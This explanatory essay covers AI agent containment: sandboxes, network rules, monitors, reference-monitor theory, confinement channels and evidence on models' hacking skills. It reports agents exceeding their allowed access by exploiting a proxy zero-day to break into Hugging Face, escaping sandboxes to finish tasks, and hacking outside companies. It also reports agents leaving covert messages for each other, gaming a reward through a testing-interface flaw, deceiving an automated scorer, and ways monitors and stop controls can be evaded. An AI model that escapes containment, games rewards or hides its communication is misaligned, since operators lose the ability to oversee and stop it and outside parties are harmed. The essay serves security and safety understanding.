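# AI vulnerability discovery and the security of AI containment

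## What contains an AI agent, and which parts of it can be attacked?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests over a network, often for hundreds of steps without a person reading each one. The companies that build and use agents confine them with software. The agent runs programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to everything outside it. Network rules limit where those programs can connect, logs record their activity, monitors raise alerts, and stop controls end a run that has gone wrong. Together, these make up the agent's containment infrastructure.

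AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, so an AI might break out of its confinement while it is still worse than people at many other things. How likely that is depends partly on what the confinement consists of, which parts the agent can reach, and how much the confinement relies on each. Engineers who design for the worst case treat the agent as untrusted, meaning they do not assume it will behave well.

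### From a command to its effect

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent that works in a rented cloud sandbox to fix a bug in a web application. The language model runs on its maker's servers and produces only text. A program around the model, called the harness, extracts the commands from that text and sends them to a machine in a data centre, where they begin to have effects.

The commands run inside a container or a virtual machine, which differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. To open a file or send data, a program has to ask the kernel through a system call. A container shares the host computer's kernel with everything else on that computer. As *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for agent sandboxes, points out, a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects every container on the machine. A virtual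 machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud, E2B and Vercel among the companies that use small virtual machines for untrusted code. Containers also remain in use. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a container for the code that Claude runs in its chat service. Anthropic hardens it with gVisor, which handles most system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel.

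A system's attack surface is the parts that an attacker can reach and send input to. For a container, it includes the host kernel's system calls, while for a virtual machine it is mostly the hypervisor and the simulated devices. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a working method of using one or more vulnerabilities. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives an example from 2024, when a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers in many agent sandboxes, let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. The flaw now has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a patch, so an operator who installs updates is safe from it.

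No such remedy exists for a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone finds or uses before those who could fix it know about it. Zero-days are not rare. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated 47 of them and earned $1,298,250. All three products in the competition's new category for coding agents proved vulnerable.

To repair the bug, the agent needs a software library, so it sends a request to the outside. Network rules determine whether the request leaves. Agents often have root (full administrator rights) inside their own virtual machine. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) notes that an agent with root can switch off any rule that the virtual machine itself enforces. It can't switch off rules on the host unless it escapes. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, only two of the six main isolation mechanisms sit outside the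 virtual machine's kernel and would still work against an agent with root. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

Network rules usually take the form of an allowlist, a list of approved destinations, but data can leak through even a short one. Anthropic learned from an outside report that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account. The allowlist had to include Anthropic because the product cannot work without that connection. The attack did not break the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that every function an agent can reach through an approved domain is part of the attack surface.

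Many operators keep a sandbox from contacting public software libraries directly by running a package proxy, an internal server that fetches libraries and passes them on. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, used a product called Artifactory for this purpose in its research environment. In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation exploited a zero-day in Artifactory, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, agents whose runs OpenAI meant to keep apart had already begun leaving each other messages on Artifactory. They did not need a vulnerability to do this, only the credentials that OpenAI had given all of them. This is closer to a misconfiguration, an error in how someone set up sound software, which an update from the maker cannot fix. After the break-in, JFrog, which makes Artifactory, released a version whose notes list eight CVEs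 credited to OpenAI, as Willison (2026) observed. Updating protects operators from a zero-day that has been made public, but those who do not update are at greater risk than before.

When the repair is ready, the agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to send it to GitHub, the site where the developer keeps the code. In the cloud version of Anthropic's coding agent, a proxy outside the sandbox handles the exchange with GitHub, so the credential never enters the sandbox, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* explains. An agent that took over the sandbox could still send requests through the proxy during the session, but it could not steal the credential.

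Anything that passes this point is outside containment, where other developers read it and automatic systems may build and run it. OpenAI has described an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then opened a public pull request, a proposed change to someone else's code, on GitHub.

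Throughout the run, a log store records commands and requests, and a monitor, often another AI model, reads the agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor in which lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word fragment) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The most serious alerts page staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes.

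An agent can do a lot in half an hour, and the arrangement depends on somebody answering. A fail-closed design, in which a broken safeguard blocks activity instead of allowing it, would end the run if nobody answered. OpenAI said in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that it was working on such a mechanism. Logs, monitors and stop controls can also be attacked, since they take input from the agent or share machines with it. Isolation can also prevent monitoring tools from seeing what the agent does. Security teams that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their detection software couldn't see inside the virtual machine that contained Claude.

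### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Only some of these parts have to be perfect, and computer security has had a way of working out which ones since 1972. That year, a panel advising the United States Air Force looked for a way to let people with different security clearances share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a table of what each user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify completely.

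GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off, even when acting for a user. The system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. The panel did not think that testing could make up for a system's size. Hired attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown.

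The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) traces the term to the evaluation criteria of the US Department of Defense. "Trusted" means only that security depends on the part. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy, and the reference monitor, whose work several proxies and gateways may share. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds the store of audit records. The language model is not part of the trusted computing base and is a possible attacker of every part of it.

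A container does poorly by this standard because its trusted computing base includes a general-purpose kernel far larger than GCOS III. The standard also explains the break-out through Artifactory, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* interprets as a case where the check was not always invoked. OpenAI's rules blocked direct connections, but the package proxy could still make outside requests on the agents' behalf.

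In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a reference monitor for coding agents along Anderson's lines. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request crosses one boundary, where the monitor releases it, refuses it, or holds it until its consequences are clearer. Nothing the agent does becomes visible outside until the monitor releases it. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent stayed about as useful as before. But the guarantee assumes that the isolation layer, the host and the monitor have no exploitable flaws, and *KAIROS* expressly excludes escapes from the isolation layer. An agent that is good at finding flaws makes that assumption doubtful. *Airlock* (2026) instead assumes that the agent has already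 escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel, so it keeps credentials and policy checks in a separate virtual machine.

Many safeguards in daily use cannot be reference monitors in Anderson's sense, because they are models or people. A rule written into the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should govern, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the text can therefore override it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves an attacker the remaining 1% to work on. Error rates in practice can be higher. The automatic approval check in Anthropic's coding agent lets through about 17% of overeager actions. Human users had approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention the more of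 them they saw. Such checks are useful against an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but they cannot guarantee that an agent that keeps trying will be stopped.

### An attacker that starts inside

Most security measures in Anderson's time were meant to keep outsiders off the machine, as many still are. Anderson distinguished external penetration by outsiders from the threat of a malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can write and run programs. A coding agent is in the malicious user's position. An outside intruder must first get some code to run on the target, for instance by deceiving an employee or exploiting a service that faces the internet. The agent's operator lets it run code from the start, because that is its job. To escape, the agent must still cross from the sandbox to the host or find a way around the network rules.

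An outsider can also exploit the agent's access. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste an ordinary-looking prompt into the company's coding agent. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, there was nothing unusual for the model's own safeguards to detect, and only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped it. Those limits work the same way whether the bad command comes from a misaligned model, a careless user or a thief.

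The operator has advantages that the victim of an ordinary intrusion lacks. It knows where the possible attacker is and when it is running. It can read every command, choose what information the agent receives, and switch the agent off. But these advantages depend on the log store, the monitor and the stop control, and the operator loses them if those parts stop working.

### The confinement problem

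A reference monitor limits what a program can access. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic account of a separate problem, how to limit what the program can pass on to others. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's service program and wants to be sure that it cannot send the data to the program's owner. It would be enough to isolate the program totally, so that it keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program, but Lampson thought this impractical because it rules out even routine requests to the operating system. He instead proposed a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The operating system must be trusted, and to deserve that trust it must block every path by which data could leak.

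Lampson sorted the paths into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for the service, but a dishonest program can encode data in that output. Covert channels are things nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary its load on the computer, and another program can read the variation as a signal.

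The first two kinds of channel appeared in the incidents of 2026. The messages on OpenAI's package proxy went through a storage channel. Lampson had warned that the main difficulty with storage channels is identifying every kind of storage, and OpenAI met this difficulty. After it rebuilt the server and removed the shared credentials, agents found another way to leave messages on it. The uploads to an approved domain at Anthropic used a legitimate channel.

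Covert channels are the hardest to close. Lampson proposed that the customer specify everything that goes into them and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. He accepted that a customer might settle for a limit on the rate of leakage. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but can close covert channels only by degrading performance unreasonably, according to a lecture summary from Purdue University. For a coding agent, the legitimate channel may be the greater worry, because the repaired code has to leave through it, so an operator can inspect the channel but can't close it.

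### Containment for AI

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. They saw containment as a temporary tool for testing such a system until its makers had given it sound values or a willingness to accept correction. They divided the work into seven problems: modelling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation when a part fails.

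Several of these problems hardly arise for Lampson's service program. An AI that learns how its sandbox works can use that knowledge to plan an attack, so manuals and security textbooks become sensitive. It might persuade its operators to release it. It might also falsify the tests meant to show whether it is safe. Babcock and colleagues therefore did not think it enough to disconnect the machine from the internet, since this protects neither the tests nor the monitors and does not stop the AI from altering the hardware it runs on.

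Babcock and colleagues looked up major virtualisation and sandboxing products in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in every one of them within the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more to come. These records cannot show how hard it would be for an AI to find the next one. Babcock and colleagues concluded that no single product would be enough. They proposed layers of dissimilar mechanisms, so that the AI can reach an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones, and tripwires that shut the AI down at signs of a breach.

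Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much it burdens its users. Light containment covers virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which researchers accept because they are convenient. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as independent real-time supervision that is tested with drills. Heavy containment needs strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it, and might restrict the AI to a handful of yes-or-no answers. Most of the containment around a coding agent in 2026 is light, a grade they thought unlikely to hold a superintelligence, but heavy containment would make the agent useless. OpenAI's monitoring, which uses a fifth as much computing power as the AI it monitors, is closer to medium.

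They used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of separate abilities that an AI might have, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation, and noted what kind of escape each would permit. An AI needs only hacking and planning to escape through vulnerabilities, not persuasiveness or skill at science. They therefore asked for upper and lower bounds on how well an AI could find particular types of vulnerability at different levels of intelligence. They had no such figures in 2017.

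## Why might containment fail before an AI is superhuman in general?

Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that an AI might escape using only hacking and planning abilities. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) argued more generally that an AI with only the abilities needed to cause a disaster would be as worrying as a superintelligence, an AI better than people at practically everything. Most writing on AI risk had concentrated on superintelligence because it would have all of those abilities. Sotala called them "crucial capabilities" and listed cyberwarfare among them, along with biological warfare and social manipulation. In a later book chapter, Sotala added that these capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

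Applied to containment, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Containment infrastructure is mostly software, and it has flaws that its operator has not found or not fixed.
2. An AI can become very good at finding and exploiting flaws while it is still mediocre at other things.
3. One successful exploit can undermine several safeguards.
4. At some point the agent will try.
5. So what decides whether containment holds is the agent's strongest relevant skill, not its average ability.

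The second premise describes an uneven capability profile, in which an AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The measure for each task is the difference between the model's score and the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. On a mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts, roughly level with the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. The mean of the two results is 0.49, which suggests a system slightly better than people and doesn't reflect its performance on either task. An operator who chose a sandbox based on that mean would underestimate the agent wherever escape depended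 on its better skill.

Morris and colleagues accept that this unevenness may be temporary. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks, but more at the puzzles, so its skills were more even. Containment could still fail if the other skills catch up, because the AI only has to become good enough at finding flaws.

### Why flaw-finding may come early

Finding flaws suits the way developers train and run AI models. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs web code. Heelan concluded that an organisation can get more of this work by paying for more computing, provided that the agent can search for solutions without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check them. Exploits are unusually easy to check because a working exploit gives someone an ability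 that the software should deny. Another program can run the exploit and test for that ability, whereas a person would have to judge an essay. Developers can also use automatic checks to reward a model during training, and Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model's abilities more uneven.

Attempts are also cheap, and many can run at once. Heelan's runs with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $30 each at the maximum budget. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break out of containers with known weaknesses, and many of the runs cost about $1. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model could use, so each tenfold increase in tokens produced a similar gain. A developer who tests a model with a small token budget can therefore miss what it would do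 with a large one.

Much containment software is open source, so a model may have been trained on the programs that confine it. Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, points out that a leading model has learned from vast amounts of source code and from the documented kinds of flaw that people use to build most exploits. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, also stresses that developers train models heavily on code. Improving a model's hacking skills further costs little. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers raised an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% for at most $36 of computing.

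Finally, a model needs to escape only once, so a success rate too low for ordinary work, such as preparing tax returns, can still be a serious problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misses an idea once will often miss it again. Anthropic has published success rates for a different kind of attack, in which someone plants instructions to hijack a model. Against Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. That is about a fiftyfold increase, although independent attempts would have reached nearly 10%.

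### Which kind of "superhuman"?

"Superhuman" can mean at least four things: better than a typical professional, better than the best individual, better than an expert team, or no better than a professional but much faster and cheaper. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing models with either a sample of all adults or a sample of experts, and they prefer expert programmers for questions about cybersecurity. Neither comparison accounts for price or what people achieve together.

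An AI might defeat containment with only the skill of a competent professional if it works much faster and more cheaply. Many flaws survive because few capable people have looked for them. Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, thinks that "a scarcity of elite attention" has protected software as much as good engineering has. The best people studied browsers and phones, because that work pays well and brings prestige, and left duller programs alone, even though the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones. An AI could find flaws in components that no expert has examined without being cleverer than an expert.

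Speed also matters for flaws that are already public. An operator who takes weeks to install an update is safe only if nobody can write an exploit in that time.

Comparing an AI with the best individual human attacker can make containment look either safer or weaker than it is. A sandbox that withstands one brilliant person for a week may still fail against a thousand ordinary searches. But specialists have attacked the leading hypervisors for years, which is more work than any one person could do. To break one, an AI would have to match an expert team, or be cheap enough to run that the number of its searches makes up for their lack of depth. CSIS says AI exceeds teams of human experts in speed and scale, but that doesn't show it has their depth. One researcher whom Ptacek consulted expected agents to produce working zero-days in nearly everything, but by varying well-documented techniques.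 Many techniques have never been written down, and it isn't clear that agents will rediscover them.

The level of skill an AI needs to break containment depends on the defences it faces. The same model may be safely contained by one company's sandbox but not by another's. Sotala made the same point about crucial capabilities in general.

### Tested parts and new parts

The first premise is that containment has flaws its operator has not fixed. But much of the software that confines agents is mature and has a good record. Anthropic reports that gVisor, the hypervisor and the Linux mechanism that filters system calls have been dependable across its products. The component that failed, a proxy that let users' documents leak, was one Anthropic had written itself. The company concluded that the layer an operator builds itself is usually the weakest. A critic could therefore argue that an operator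 who uses only mature components has little to fear from undiscovered flaws.

Operators can rarely avoid writing some of their containment themselves, because a useful agent has to reach files and services, and those connections differ between products. Established containment software also owes its good security record partly to years when few experts were examining it. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits had an OpenAI model try to break out of an ordinary virtual machine, and the model escaped through previously unreported flaws (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). It did not escape from Firecracker, virtualisation software with a deliberately small attack surface, but it froze the host computer.

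Operators also leave known flaws in place. Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it did not patch a flaw in the server's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. The first premise is close to certain for whole containment systems as companies build them now, but much less certain for a single small component, where good engineering might make it false.

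### Rehearsal and detection

All the reasons for expecting early skill assume that the agent can try things out. Heelan's third condition that makes a task easier to automate is that the agent can work out a solution offline before using it. Writing an exploit usually meets this condition, but moving through a company's network does not, because part of the search happens on live systems, where one mistake can get the intruder shut out for good. Heelan therefore thought the exploit experiments were weaker evidence about such work. A confined agent may face the same difficulty, since it may not know which hypervisor it runs on, what the network rules allow or what sets off the monitor, and it has no spare copy of these to practise on.

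A confined AI can sometimes make its own copy of a standard component. In Trail of Bits' test, which ran for about 12 hours, the agent fetched source code and research papers, built small test cases and abandoned approaches that failed. It also had advantages that most confined agents lack. The tester started it outside the virtual machine, let it download software and restarted the computer whenever it froze. An agent without internet access would have to rely on what it absorbed in training and what it can learn from inside. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for a hypervisor to hold malicious AIs, treats learning from inside as a distinct threat, since an AI might examine the hypervisor and the hardware to subvert them later.

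It is harder for an agent to practice attacks on a company's own proxy or monitor, because it has no copy and can test only the one in use. Anthropic also found these parts the weakest, so an operator has good reason to keep their details secret. Secrecy helps less when a company runs thousands of agents behind the same safeguards. If the agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's did through the package server, each can build on what the others found.

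Testing the real system can also reveal an escape attempt. In longer runs of their container tests, Marchand and colleagues found that models often crashed the sandbox they were trying to escape. All 14 failures by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ended with an unresponsive sandbox, as did 47% to 65% of the failures by three other models, typically early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues scored these crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent from acting.

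Detection greatly reduces the chance that an agent will eventually break containment through repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, alerts the operator with probability c, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. If the agent can keep trying indefinitely, the chance that it succeeds before triggering an alert is p/(p + c). With a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of an alert on each attempt, this is about 9%. Without alerts, the chance of success would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew.

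Detection only works if the first alert stops every copy of the agent until someone has fixed the weakness. If an alert merely ends one run and the next starts afresh, the agent again has unlimited attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a wasted alert. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The people who led the response to the server's failure in July did not know about the board, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. An agent can also do much of its search without setting off alerts, by reading code and reasoning about it. Detection is therefore much more effective against an agent that has to experiment on its own sandbox than against one that arrives with a finished exploit.

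### What one escape gains

The third premise depends on safeguards sharing parts. An agent that takes control of a host's kernel also controls any network rules and logging software on that host. Ptacek goes further and argues that, to an agent, a stack of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors is "an iterated version of the same problem". A friend of Ptacek's at a large software company disagreed, expecting layered defences to keep exploitation difficult even after flaws become easy to find. Layers protect much better when they are independent. An agent with a one-in-ten chance against each of three independent layers would get through all three once in a thousand attempts, but if all three rely on the same kernel, it may need only one exploit.

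Even a complete escape from the sandbox may achieve little. The agent would gain access to more systems, but the language model would still run on its maker's servers, so the maker could end the run. To continue elsewhere, the agent would have to copy a very large model, find computers that can run it, pay for them and stay hidden. Morris and colleagues argue that an AI with very uneven abilities may lack the breadth for complex plans and would still depend on people to fill its gaps. It may therefore pose less risk of loss of control than an AI with more even abilities.

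This is a good reason not to equate escape with catastrophe, but containment can fail badly long before that point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed another company without first acquiring computers or money of their own. Containment can also fail without an agent leaving the company that runs it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running covertly inside an AI company, on computers the company pays for. Ajeya Cotra, who helped the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the break-in, expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months. That is one investigator's forecast, and such a deployment would require concealment and long planning as well as exploits.

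Any escape route requires several skills, and the agent's weakest skill among them limits its chances on that route. To escape through a kernel flaw, for example, it has to find the flaw, write reliable code and keep track of a long search. Containment is only as good as its resistance to the route that best fits the agent's strengths. Skills that no route requires, such as solving visual puzzles, affect the agent's average ability but not its chances of escape.

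The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects escape as a measure of danger. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra published in Asterisk, he said that people should assume every model will be able to escape and reproduce itself. Anyone who plans on that assumption accepts that containment may fail and has to rely on other safeguards.

### An agent with no wish to leave

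An agent with no aim beyond its task could still have a reason to attack its sandbox if doing so would help it complete that task. This is possible even though skill at finding flaws does not give an AI a desire for freedom, and developers train their models to follow instructions.

A sandbox may keep an agent from finishing its task, for example by blocking access to a file or software package that the task depends on. The agent may treat the refused connection as one more error to work around. Because developers reward models for finishing difficult tasks, the agent looks for another way. An agent that is good at finding flaws may then find one in the sandbox, even if it has no desire to escape.

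Developers have already seen containment fail. Anthropic says that its Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Marchand and colleagues recall that in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model read protected files by using a misconfiguration on the computer running a hacking test. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent exploited an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Its reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in, agents increasingly probed the surrounding systems, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced this behavior. In July, the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

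Claude models also entered real companies' systems while carrying out tasks they were given in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* quotes Anthropic's first account, in which the company saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and blamed the test set-up more than the models. In some runs, a model recognised a system as real and carried on because it assumed that this was part of the challenge. METR has since agreed to investigate independently.

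How hard an agent tries varies from model to model. When Marchand and colleagues told models to escape, GPT-5.2 stopped acting before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Developers can probably influence this. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of the July incident, and an agent that can report a task as impossible has less reason to break something. But escape attempts need not be common for the premise to hold. If one run in 100,000 leads to an attempt, a company that carries out a million runs should expect about ten. An outsider can also give an agent a motive by planting instructions in a file.

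An agent that is only trying to finish its task also has less reason to hide from people. Cotra found that the July agents put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer and little into deceiving human investigators. An operator is therefore more likely to catch such an agent than to catch one that plans how to evade its monitors, as long as someone acts on the first alert.

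## Has flaw-finding run ahead of AI's other abilities?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their software. It said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That is a weaker claim than "superhuman", because it excludes the best specialists. It also compares AI with people, while the second premise of the containment argument compares an AI's hacking with its other abilities.

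### What Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container without internet access, started its coding agent inside, and gave the agent a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies worked in parallel, each focusing on a different file, and Anthropic started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Most targets were open-source programs.

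The team mainly looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. It chose these partly because a standard tool detects them automatically, so imagined flaws can be ruled out. Another copy of the model then filtered out flaws that were real but trivial. Hired specialists checked the most serious reports by hand before Anthropic sent them to the people who maintain the software. In 198 such checks, the specialists gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level of it in 98% of cases.

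One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, a widely used kind of containment software. The flaw let a virtual machine write into the host's memory, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit.

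Anthropic reported thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. That total relies mostly on the model's own ratings, and the 198 checks support those ratings but cannot confirm the unchecked ones. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published, so it withheld the details of nearly all of them. For some, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had the reports in April, but not that they were correct.

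Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, which Mozilla patched in the next version. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so an attacker would have needed further exploits to take over a user's computer. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four browser flaws in an exploit that also got past the sandboxes.

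Another of Anthropic's tests shows the same pattern. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (basic) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes in the two lowest grades as Opus 4.6 did. It also reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 had never got beyond grade 3. Mythos Preview was therefore better at finding flaws, but it improved more at exploiting them.

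### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar view after reviewing the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some observers had thought the two models equal, partly because evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

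Epoch AI found no comparable test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it used the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations had begun to search much harder, with up to $100 million of usage credits from Anthropic, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weak evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves, because recognising a flaw already pointed out is much easier than finding it in a large program.

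Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, is a better test. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to search the code for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Mozilla was more impressed and considered the model as good as elite researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier models. Its clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

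Another weakness of flaw-finding tests is that models remember code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed. This doesn't work on a flaw that was already in the original, which is why Anthropic relied on zero-days to test Mythos Preview. But remembering the original would help an agent find a mistake that an operator introduced while modifying open-source containment software.

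The jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws probably matters more for containment than any gain in finding them, because escaping through a zero-day takes both skills and exploitation was the weaker one until 2026. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble them into a complete attack.

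### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence from outside the AI companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

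AISI later retested Mythos Preview using the stronger April version. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), that version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The networks had planted vulnerabilities and no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the models could attack small, weakly defended networks once they had access.

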